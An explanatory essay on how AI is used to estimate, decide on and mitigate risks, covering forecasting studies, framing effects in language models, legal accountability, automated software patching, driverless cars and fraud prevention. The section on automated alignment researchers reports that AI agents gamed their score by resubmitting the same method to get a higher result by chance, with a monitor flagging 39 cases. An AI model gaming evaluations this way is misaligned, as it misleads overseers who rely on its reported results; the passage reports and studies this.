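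The data don't support Pinto and colleagues' conclusion that the models underestimate risk. Nobody knows how risky an imaginary company is, and a rating of 3.6 doesn't stand for any probability or sum of money. The human participants may have been too cautious. Their ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44, larger than the gap of 1.66 between them and the models. Only 21 of the 50 participants worked in information security. ChatGPT 5 averaged 2.92 and the less senior participants averaged 3.12, a difference that chance could explain. On a few questions, individual models gave higher ratings than the people did.

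Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used real units. They wanted to know how much harm criminals could do with AI systems of increasing skill. Their calculation is frequency times severity, with the frequency split into parts:

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into the network and then moving through it.

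Nine security experts estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware against small firms. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons and revised the figures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also made the estimates while playing five different experts.

The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, two estimates that are each 70% lower make the result about eleven times smaller. The estimates of total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

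The model also failed a check that doesn't require knowing the true risk. The researchers described each level of AI skill by the hardest task a system could complete in a standard security test, and explained that it could complete all the easier ones too. A more skilled system should never help an attacker less, yet for some factors the model gave a lower estimate for a harder task. The experts' combined estimates rose steadily with task difficulty, though seeing all the tasks side by side may have helped them. Individual experts also made mistakes. One gave the same figure at every level, and another gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI.

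Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all nine experts could be far from the truth. Newer models may behave differently from the 2025 models used in both studies, but a better model would not supply the missing answers.

### Rare and severe events

The lack of answers is most serious for events such as a banking collapse or a refinery explosion, where a bad estimate can do the most damage. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) point out that a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, is in a systemic financial crisis one year in 43, which leaves very few crises to learn from.

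Each crisis also develops differently, though they share broad causes: heavy borrowing, a rush for cash in times of stress, and too little knowledge of who owes what to whom. The 2008 crisis developed through risky American mortgages that banks had packaged into complicated securities, and it became obvious only afterwards that this was the place to look.

The size of the initial loss does not indicate how severe a crisis will be either. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann calculate that even if half of those mortgages had failed, the losses would have been under $250 billion. The stock market crash of October 1987 cost about $600 billion in the United States and hardly affected the wider economy. A model that judged severity by the initial loss would have wrongly ranked the 1987 crash as the more severe of the two.

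Much of the danger in a crisis is endogenous risk, which means risk created or changed by the reactions of those who are trying to manage it. When prices fall, each bank sells to protect itself, and the selling pushes prices down further. Records from calm years contain little sign of this. (AI may also speed such reactions up.)

Danielsson therefore considers AI well suited to routine risk management but badly suited to preventing crises. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) call this combination a trap, because institutions learn to trust AI on ordinary days and then rely on it in a crisis, when it is least reliable. Danielsson repeats the warning in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from August 2026.

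The arithmetic supports the part of the argument about scarce data. Suppose a chemical plant has run for 30 years without an explosion. If the chance of an explosion were 10% a year, the chance of 30 clean years would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. That would be lucky but not absurd. Statisticians often draw the line at 5%, which gives the highest yearly probability p that the record still allows:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.095

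If a plant has run for 30 years without an event, the yearly chance of one could still be almost 10%, or it could be one in a million. No method can narrow that range from the plant's record alone, whether a person or an AI applies it.

This counts against human experts just as much. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann accept that human regulators missed the danger before 2008, but in 2017 they argued that people would still do better than AI because people know history and can reason from theory. That was a fair point about the AI of the time, such as their own example of a program that plays the board game Go. It is a weaker point about language models, which have been trained on much financial history and theory. In his 2026 slides, Danielsson claims only that AI has "no inherent advantages" in preventing crises, which is easier to defend.

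The 2024 paper's claim that AI won't help much to predict crises also looks too strong. A footnote in the same paper cites three studies in which AI gave better warning signals, though it adds that this advantage may not extend to unprecedented crises. Researchers can also pool data from many countries. The OECD's 38 members provide 1,140 country-years over three decades, and if one in 43 is a crisis year, that would give about 27 crisis years. These aren't independent, since a single global crisis hits many countries at once. But they might be enough to show that a country with fast-growing debt is in more danger than usual, even if they can't show which security will fail.

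Engineers also get around the shortage by splitting a rare event into more common ones. Suppose a tank overflows only if a valve sticks (once in 50 years), the alarm then fails (one time in 20) and the operator misses the rising level (one time in 10). Multiplying these gives one overflow in 10,000 years. A language model can look up the failure rates and multiply them, but this is valid only if the three failures have no common cause. If a flood that comes once in 500 years would jam the valve, short out the alarm and drive the operator from the building, overflows are about 21 times as likely as calculated.

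### Judging an estimate

The best evidence for an estimate is a record of accurate estimates on similar questions. Success with elections doesn't show that a system can estimate pump failures. The record also has to include many estimates. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 10% chance, about 10 should happen, but anything from 4 to 16 would be unremarkable.

Small probabilities are even harder to check. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and the forecaster says 0.1%. The expected Brier score is less than 1% worse than for a forecast of 1%, but the estimate of the average loss is ten times too small. A system could therefore win forecasting tournaments and still badly misjudge the rare risks that worry safety engineers.

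An AI system can quickly build a long forecasting record by "forecasting" events that have already happened, but its training data may have included the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers claiming AI beats superforecasters rely on such tests. Forecasts recorded before the event are much better evidence.

When there is no record, a manager can at least check the model's estimates for contradictions. She can ask for the chance of a breach and, in a fresh conversation, the chance of no breach, and see whether they add up to 100%. The chance over five years should be at least as high as the chance over one year. She should also rephrase the question without changing its meaning. Pinto and colleagues ran each model five times and averaged the results, which evens out random variation but doesn't test the effect of wording. If a paraphrase moves the answer from 2% to 8%,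 her decision should make sense at both figures.

She should also ask for ranges, and later count how often the true value fell inside them. About nine in ten of the 90% ranges should contain it. Answers that agree closely don't necessarily reflect knowledge. In Murray and colleagues' study, the five simulated experts agreed with each other more closely than the nine real ones did, perhaps only because a single model played all five.

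Agreement with human experts is the hardest evidence to interpret, since a system can match their answers by repeating them. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a little-known group called Vaticinus Research, looked for this kind of copying in 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It found that the models added almost nothing to the price in a busy prediction market, while superforecasters added far more in the one human round available. Other researchers should check the result before anyone relies on it. The concern about copying is still reasonable, because a model can get a good Brier score by copying a good market price, and a factory has no market in pump failures to copy from.

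One way to test whether an AI system adds anything to the experts' estimates is to collect theirs first and keep them from the system. Once the outcomes are known, the manager can check whether the average of the experts' and the system's estimates is more accurate than the experts' alone. If it is, the system has added information the experts lacked. The manager won't live long enough to run this test on an explosion expected once in a thousand years. Close agreement between the system and the experts would then mean only that the system gives the answer they would have given, including any mistake they share.

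## Deciding which risks to accept and what to do about the rest

Even a perfect estimate of a risk doesn't determine what to do about it. Risk managers usually consider four responses, and the small manufacturer that expects a ransomware attack once in ten years could use any of them.

The firm can avoid the risk by giving up the activity that creates it, for example by disconnecting its machines from the internet and taking orders by phone. It can reduce the risk by making an attack less likely or less damaging, for example by keeping spare copies of its files offline. It can transfer the risk, usually by buying insurance. Or it can accept the risk and cover any losses from an attack out of its own funds.

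Firms often combine these options. This one might keep backups, insure against the largest losses and accept the small ones. Insurance transfers only the financial loss, since an insurer can't deliver late orders or win back lost customers. Accepting a risk means looking at it and deciding to keep it, so if nobody at the firm has thought about ransomware, the firm is running that risk without having accepted it.

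### Same estimates, different choices

Suppose Tom and Priya each own half of the manufacturer, and an insurer offers to cover the whole loss for £45,000 a year. The loss averages £30,000 a year, so the insurance costs £15,000 more than it pays out on average.

Tom would rather accept the risk and keep the £15,000. He owns other businesses and could live with losing this one. Priya has all her savings in the firm, and the worst attack, which has a 1% chance each year and would cost £2.1 million, would close it. She works out the chance of at least one such loss in ten years:

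1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

She won't accept an almost 10% chance of losing everything. She also thinks taking that risk would be unfair to the firm's 40 employees, who would lose their jobs if it closed but wouldn't share in the money saved on premiums.

They agree on every probability and every price but differ in risk appetite, meaning how much weight they give to cost, the worst outcome and the people who would bear it. Neither has made a mistake, and more data about ransomware wouldn't settle the argument.

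A better option might settle the disagreement. Suppose offline backups would limit the damage from any attack to £100,000. If they cost £12,000 a year, the average total is £22,000 and the worst year costs £112,000, which should suit both owners. If they cost £30,000 a year, the average total is £40,000 and Tom would again prefer to accept the risk. An AI system could help a great deal by finding and pricing such options, even if it never chose which one to use.

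### Two reasons for leaving the choice to people

People who want to keep humans in charge of this step tend to argue both that AI lacks the judgement to choose well and that people must choose however good AI becomes, because people answer for the result. An article in Business News about Clew, a company that sells risk management software, combines these arguments in its claim that AI "cannot replicate judgement, ethical reasoning or leadership accountability".

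The claims about judgement and accountability need different evidence. Judgement is a skill, so researchers can test for it, and the answer may change with the next model. Laws and employers assign accountability, so an AI can't gain it by scoring well on a test.

### How wording changes a model's choice

Good judgement requires, at a minimum, that irrelevant details don't change the choice. In a standard psychological test of this, a health official can either save 200 of 600 people for certain, or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In another version, the safe option is described as 400 people certainly dying. The outcomes are identical, but people tend to choose the safe option in the first version and gamble in the second.

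Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave this problem and three like it to six models. With no further information, all six chose the safe option less often when the wording described losses, by 27 to 79 percentage points. The models could also open cards with further details, such as cost and timing, before choosing. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards gave reasons against gambling, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that the wording itself had less influence. Most of the models were older, and all had to answer without reasoning first.

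Reasoning seems to help. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, had 20 models and 360 people choose between gambles. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, mostly picked the gamble with the higher average payoff, however the researchers worded the choice. The wording strongly affected the other models, which were conversational, and affected people less. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles.

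Always picking the option with the highest average payoff is also a risk appetite, and it is close to Tom's. A model that did this would be consistent, because it would turn down Priya's insurance however the broker described it, but that would be the wrong decision for her.

A model that chooses consistently between gambles can still give inconsistent advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about decisions such as whether to have a treatment or make an investment. Each had two versions that worded the same probability differently, such as a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of not succeeding. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and the answer differed between versions in 32.4% of cases. The figure was 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models whose choices between gambles Ge and colleagues had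 found consistent.

Only 0.6% of cases flipped between "yes" and "no". The most common change was from "uncertain" to "no" when the question mentioned failure. Ge and colleagues didn't offer "uncertain" as an answer, which may explain part of the difference. In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues restated the probability in a standard form, which a firm could do cheaply, and the share of changed answers fell from 34.2% to 6.7%.

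### Whose risk appetite a model follows

A model may also judge a danger correctly and still take more risk than its user would want. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) measured judgment and risk-taking separately by asking six models and 100 people both to rate the danger in a situation and to act on it. The tasks were steering a drone in wind, sorting patients by urgency and investing money.

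Five of the models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The people's attitudes varied much more than the models' did. Five models are a small sample, and in the drone task the rating came after the flight, so it may partly reflect how the flight went. If the pattern holds, though, a hospital that replaces one model with another could become bolder or more cautious without anyone deciding that it should.

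Instructions can change a model's attitude to risk much more than switching models does. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had models play companies racing to develop AI. In each round a company chose a slow, safe move or a fast, unsafe one. The more often the winner had played unsafe, the more likely it was to lose everything. In races with three to five players, GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about 84% of the time with no assigned character, 3% with a cautious character and 99% with a bold one. Across the models that played the full range of characters, switching from the most cautious character to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points.

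*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in simulated gambling. In the study, GPT-4.1 started with either $10,000 and an instruction to preserve wealth, or $50 and an instruction to take calculated risks. The "poor" gambler played sessions 34 times as long as the "rich" one. Since the money and the instruction changed together, the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

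Telling a model to be careful can also lead it to make more mistakes on tasks that don't call for caution. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested models on deferred acceptance, a procedure for matching people with places, such as pupils with schools. Participants do best by listing their true preferences, whatever their attitude to risk. But telling the models to be risk-averse raised their error rate from 4.2% to 18.8%.

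*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found that two OpenAI models were more risk-averse than the survey respondents they were imitating, and that the models' attitudes to risk differed between English and Chinese prompts.

Earlier work pointed to the opposite problem. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) trained a small model to be harmless, helpful and honest. It then gave risk-averse answers 98% of the time, and telling it to love risk did not easily reverse this. The newer models in these experiments seem too easily swayed by instructions. They will follow almost any stated risk appetite, so whoever writes the prompt is setting the appetite, perhaps without realising it.

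### Who answers for the decision

The claim about accountability rests on law, and the best-known rule is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* sets out people's right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right covers decisions such as refusing a loan, however accurate the software is.

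A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains that the firm must then protect the person's interests, which may include letting them obtain human intervention.

A firm can't necessarily escape the rule by having an employee approve a score. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But Article 22 protects only individuals who have a decision made about them, so it doesn't apply to whether Tom and Priya should buy insurance.

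The rule could also change. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that the United Kingdom has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the regulation. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) says that the Digital Omnibus, a package of EU amendments, would have stopped Article 22 from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi, a digital rights group that opposed the change, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states dropped it.

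Company law also covers decisions that don't concern a particular customer. In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, skill and diligence. They may delegate work to staff or software, but they remain responsible for supervising it. In non-binding recommendations, the Financial Stability Board likewise places responsibility for AI at financial firms with their boards and senior management. It suggests that they consider prohibiting some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas.

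People must choose the risk appetite and the rules that express it, but they don't have to decide each case. A bank's board can approve a rule for blocking payments and let software apply it a million times a day. The directors still have to answer for the rule when a court or a regulator asks why the bank adopted it. A better model wouldn't relieve them of that responsibility, because nobody can fine a model or ban it from running a company.

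### The case for letting a rule decide

People also make risk decisions inconsistently. The 50 people who rated the imaginary technology company's security disagreed widely about identical answers. Chandramouli and Gernand also gave their four problems to 198 students. When students read no more than one card before deciding, they chose the safe option 19 percentage points more often if the wording described gains. The comparison is rough because the gain problems always came first and covered different topics. Still, a loan applicant shouldn't get a different decision because of how a form describes the risk or which officer reviews it.

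A written risk appetite can remove much of this variation. Suppose Tom and Priya agree that the chance of losing more than £500,000 in a year must stay below 0.5%. Software can compare that limit with the estimates and rule out accepting the ransomware risk, because the chance of such a loss would be 1%. It would allow either the insurance or the backups. It would give the same answer even on a busy day, and both owners could read the rule and argue about it, which they can't do with a manager's instinct. Financial firms already write limits of this kind, which the Financial Stability Board calls risk tolerance, meaning the boundaries of the specific risks a firm can take or withstand.

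This is a good reason to automate far more risk decisions than many boards would find comfortable. But software also applies a bad rule consistently. If the limit is wrong, every decision near it is wrong in the same direction, whereas the errors of ten inconsistent managers partly cancel out. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) describes a related trade-off in AI systems that decide clinical cases as a group, where giving the chair a character reduces noise but adds bias.

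### Where written criteria run out

Tom and Priya's rule looks at one risk at a time. Suppose the firm has 50 independent risks, each with a 0.4% yearly chance of a loss above £500,000. Every one of them passes, but the chance of at least one such loss in a year is:

1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 0.18

The owners could add a limit for all risks together, once somebody had noticed the problem.

A limit in pounds also leaves out harm that nobody has priced. If the stolen files included the home address of a customer hiding from a violent former partner, the firm's own loss might be small. The rule would let the owners accept that risk, but most people would think they shouldn't.

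Two rules can also conflict. A bank may limit both its fraud losses and the number of honest customers it locks out, then face a new scam that makes it impossible to stay within both limits. Somebody has to decide which limit to relax. It's also unclear how to apply a rule with a 0.5% threshold when the estimate is between 0.1% and 2%, so the owners have to decide whether to treat such cases as above or below the threshold.

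An AI system would be useful for finding such gaps, because it could test the rules on thousands of invented cases. It could also fill the gaps by guessing what the owners would want. But then it would be setting part of their risk appetite, and the experiments with assigned characters suggest that its answer might depend on a single sentence in the prompt. Tom and Priya should therefore see any rule it proposes before it takes effect.

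### Deciding with AI advice

In the usual compromise, the system recommends and a person decides. This can produce worse decisions than the system would make alone, even though it sounds safe.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

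People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This loss appeared in tasks where people chose from fixed options (g = −0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.19), though there were few such results and the gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

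How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was better alone. In one experiment, AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people managed 55%, and together they reached 69%. When the task was to identify birds, AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the AI's advice. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference on average.

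These experiments predate the current models. As AI improves, more tasks should become like the hotel reviews, where adding a person lowers the accuracy. Forecasting may already be close to this. The experiments also scored performance on measures such as accuracy, so they are more relevant to estimating the chance of a ransomware attack than to choosing between Tom's priorities and Priya's. If a person overrules the system because she cares more about the employees, we can't use an accuracy score to judge whether she was right.

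Zhang and colleagues' more recent study found that the wording of a question can affect the advice itself. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers on a five-point scale without knowing how the question had been worded. They rated the advice as presenting more risk (3.51 against 3.24) and as more directive (3.55 against 3.23) when the question had mentioned failure. A worried manager who asks about the chance of failure may therefore get a firmer warning than a colleague who asks about the chance of success, and may take it as independent confirmation of the worry. The study doesn't show how often this would change a decision, because the readers only rated the answers.

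Vaccaro and colleagues think that people and AI would do better if each did the parts of a task they do best. Only three of the experiments tried this, and the results were positive but too uncertain to rely on. The division is fairly clear for Tom and Priya. Before they see any recommendation, they should write down the largest loss they are willing to risk, and then ask the system which options stay within that limit. They should also ask the question twice, once giving the chance of ruin within ten years (say, 10%) and once giving the chance of avoiding it (90%), because the advice should be the same.

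## Mitigating and preventing harm

Tom and Priya can choose offline backups in an afternoon, but someone still has to install them and check that they restore the files. For a few kinds of risk, AI systems now do the practical work themselves. They repair faulty programs, cut off intruders, steer cars around pedestrians and take failing machines out of service. Enough of these systems have been in use for long enough to have a track record.

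### Repairing software flaws

A patch is a change to a program that removes a flaw. Systems that write patches usually start from an input that makes the program crash. A language model looks for the cause and rewrites the code. Other software then checks that the program still compiles, that the same input no longer crashes it, and that it still passes its developers' tests. If a check fails, the model reads the error and tries again.

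In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems searched for and repaired software flaws for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, according to the corrected figures in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), though they first announced 70. The systems found 54 of the 63 (86%) and repaired 43 (68%).

DARPA gives an average of 45 minutes per patch and $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the $152 is the cost of one success of any kind, which might only be proof that a flaw exists. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw they repaired. The $8,300 figure overstates the cost of a patch, because the money also paid for the search, for 11 patches to real flaws, and for seven teams doing much of the same work.

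Many of the patches submitted in the contest were wrong. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that 84% of the winning team's patches were accurate, compared with 32% and 23% for two other teams. One team reached 100%. It ran many test inputs through each repaired program for five minutes before submitting the patch, though it may also have had easier flaws to repair.

A patch can pass automatic checks and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also gave the flaws to Claude Code, a general programming agent, along with inputs that triggered them. Its patches passed every automatic check for 53 of the 63 flaws, but two reviewers found that the patches for 20 of those 53 were incorrect. Some cut off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing the cause. One patch to an image program prevented the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours.

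That agent ran on a model from early 2025, but newer models have the same trouble with hard cases. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws that became public between March and May 2026. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and didn't wrongly change anything else. Of 6,080 valid attempts, 26.0% succeeded, according to eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*.

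A well-run repair team would probably do better than 26%. In *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, researchers at the password company 1Password deliberately chose complicated flaws and sometimes gave the models wrong information. The two models that wrote the patches also graded them. The company accepts that its constraints may have held the models back.

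Still, the main expense appears to be human review. SecurityBrief UK reports that writing and checking one patch in the study cost $2.11 with one model and $2.81 with the other, so a successful patch cost about $8 to $11. But a person has to pick out the successful ones. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) cites an estimate of 16 minutes for a person to review a patch. If about one patch in four is sound, each sound patch takes about an hour of skilled work to find.

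Ordinary testing is a poor way to check whether an AI-written patch has removed a security flaw. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) examined 319 LLM-written patches for 64 security flaws in Java programs and found 24.8% fully correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, the patches averaged 0.83 for keeping the program working and 0.25 for removing the flaw. A bank that checked only whether its payment system still ran would accept many patches that left the flaw in place.

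### From a patch to a protected computer

After someone writes a good patch, the program's maintainers have to accept and release it, and users have to install it. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Seven researchers confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out a fix, which took about two days per project, according to the Taiwanese news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026). By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws, but only 14 of those fixes had reached an official release.

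Other projects have had similar acceptance rates. Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, counts 38 accepted fixes from 59 reports of flaws in Linux. In June, Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported that maintainers had accepted 37 patches, and listed 64 public proposals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026) reports that software had automatically marked over 500,000 findings from OpenAI's Codex Security tool as fixed. The two smaller counts are more convincing because maintainers could refuse a bad fix.

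Acceptance isn't proof either. Mierczuk and colleagues use two patches from Patch the Planet to illustrate the limits of AI repair.

AI can also seem to save more time than it does. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* compares the contest's 45 minutes with the 491 days that health care organisations take on average to patch a vulnerability. The 45 minutes cover writing a patch, but the organisations presumably spend much of the 491 days testing it with old medical equipment and finding a time to switch that equipment off. Cybersecurity Dive reports that operators of critical infrastructure often struggle to test patches on their customised devices, and that Theori, which came third in the contest, had signed agreements with fewer than five such operators.

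### Containing an intrusion

If attackers are already inside a network, there may be no time to write a patch. An intruder who controls one computer usually tries to reach others. The security company CrowdStrike reported that criminals took 48 minutes on average to do this in 2024, and that the fastest took 51 seconds, which may be too short for an analyst to open the alert.

Security software can respond to an attack within seconds by disabling a stolen account and cutting the affected computer off from the network. Microsoft, which sells such software, has said that its version stops a ransomware attack in three minutes on average. That figure doesn't show how many honest employees the software locked out.

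A wrong decision can do as much damage as an attack. In April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to misidentify a core Windows file as a virus and quarantine it. Many customers' computers then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. The software was far simpler than a modern AI system, but any program that can isolate a computer can make a similar mistake on thousands of them at once.

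The harm from a false alarm depends on which machine the software disconnects. An accountant can wait twenty minutes for somebody to reconnect a laptop, but if the software disconnects the server that holds a hospital's drug charts, nurses may not know what to give their patients in that time.

### Driverless cars

Software in a driverless car has to avoid hazards within a second or two. Driverless cars have been on public roads long enough for their crashes to be compared with those of human drivers.

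The most detailed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, several of whom work for Waymo. It covers Waymo's driverless trips in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Because such crashes are rare, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 99%. The cars also had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

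These comparisons are difficult because people often don't report small crashes, whereas driverless car companies must report theirs, and because city streets differ from motorways. The researchers adjusted for both. Insurance claims provide a partial check, because claimants have their own reasons to report a crash. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance.

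Deaths are too rare for the same treatment. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, worked out in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers, whose crashes then killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. They used the same 5% line as in the example of the chemical plant:

(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 275 million miles

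The 56.7 million miles in the Waymo study are about a fifth of that. The fleet has driven many more miles since, but after each software change it is unclear how much the earlier miles still count.

Crash records also omit dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin. These violations wouldn't have appeared in the injury figures unless a car had hit a child. Even so, a reduction of this size over tens of millions of miles is the best evidence so far that a machine can prevent serious harm without a person approving each action.

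### AI researchers that repair other AI systems

Developers of AI models also have risks to mitigate, including alignment failures, in which a model behaves in ways they don't want. It might flatter users, reveal private information or make claims that the information available to it suggests are false. Developers can often reduce these failures by training the model further, but finding a training method that works takes many experiments.

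*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study, used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to try to mitigate ten alignment failures. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a training method, wrote it up and waited for a separate monitor to approve the code. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and started again.

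The score came from three to five public tests of the failure. For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. They combined the results using the geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the matching root. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, compared with 33% under an ordinary average, so an agent couldn't do well by neglecting one test. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

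For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models, but they didn't fully fix the failures. In two runs on flattery, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

The agents did better than human researchers, but the comparison wasn't equal. Twenty-eight researchers with safety experience each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in every case, after 6.4 hours on average. At the study's rates, five agents cost $128 in model fees for that time, excluding the cost of the computer that trained the models, and one researcher costs $1,200 for eight hours. But the agents could test and improve their ideas, while the researchers submitted theirs without seeing any results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scores,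 so some of it is due to luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

The agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, most often because an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

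All of this depends on people already knowing about a failure and having good tests for it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research has no such tests. An automated programme could then produce convincing work with a serious mistake that neither people nor agents notice, and developers would trust an unsafe model as a result. Chen and colleagues accept this limit. Their study shows that agents can reduce a failure that people have defined and can measure. That is useful, but the most dangerous failures may be those that nobody has written a test for.

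### Acting before anything goes wrong

Maintenance crews used to replace many parts at a fixed age. In 1978 Nowlan and Heap, who studied maintenance at United Airlines, found that an age limit could help with only 11% of aircraft components, because the others didn't wear out on a predictable schedule. With predictive maintenance, crews instead check each part for signs of trouble, such as unusual vibration or heat, and replace it when a failure seems close.

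Some parts give no warning before they fail. In a 2007 study of more than 100,000 hard drives, Google researchers found that 56% of the drives that failed had shown nothing on any of the four most informative warning signals. A better model could not predict those failures from these four signals alone.

Narya, a system Microsoft uses in its data centres, has been more successful (Levy et al., 2020). It predicts which computers are about to fail and chooses what to do about each one, such as moving customers' programs elsewhere or restarting the machine. It tries different responses on similar computers, compares how often customers' programs are interrupted, and shifts towards whatever works best, so it doesn't rely on engineers to know the best response. Over 15 months in use, it reduced interruptions by 26% on average compared with the fixed rules it replaced.

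Banks prevent losses in much the same way when they block a suspicious payment before the money leaves. The Financial Stability Board warns that a firm without AI may find fraud harder to manage. In 2018, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a machine-learning model on about 1.8 million card payments from a large bank. The model raised 54% fewer false alarms than a conventional one. With the same improvement, the imaginary bank whose agent locked up to a thousand honest customers out of their accounts each day would lock out up to about 460.

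UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that its members prevented £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, or 67p of every pound that criminals tried to take. That figure depends on how correctly the banks judged which of the payments they stopped were fraudulent. If a quarter of the £1.45 billion had been legitimate payments, the share would fall to 60p.

### Measuring events that didn't happen

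A bank learns about the frauds it missed when the victims complain. It has much more trouble learning which of the payments it blocked were legitimate, because nobody sees how a blocked payment would have turned out. Some honest customers call the bank, but others use a different card and say nothing.

This also spoils the data that the system learns from. Suppose the model blocks every large payment to a new furniture shop, and the bank records all blocked payments as fraud. Engineers then train the next version on records that look like overwhelming evidence that the shop's customers are criminals. If the bank leaves blocked payments out of the records instead, the next version learns nothing about the payments that the current one rates as riskiest. Lenders have the same problem with loans they refuse, since they never find out who would have repaid.

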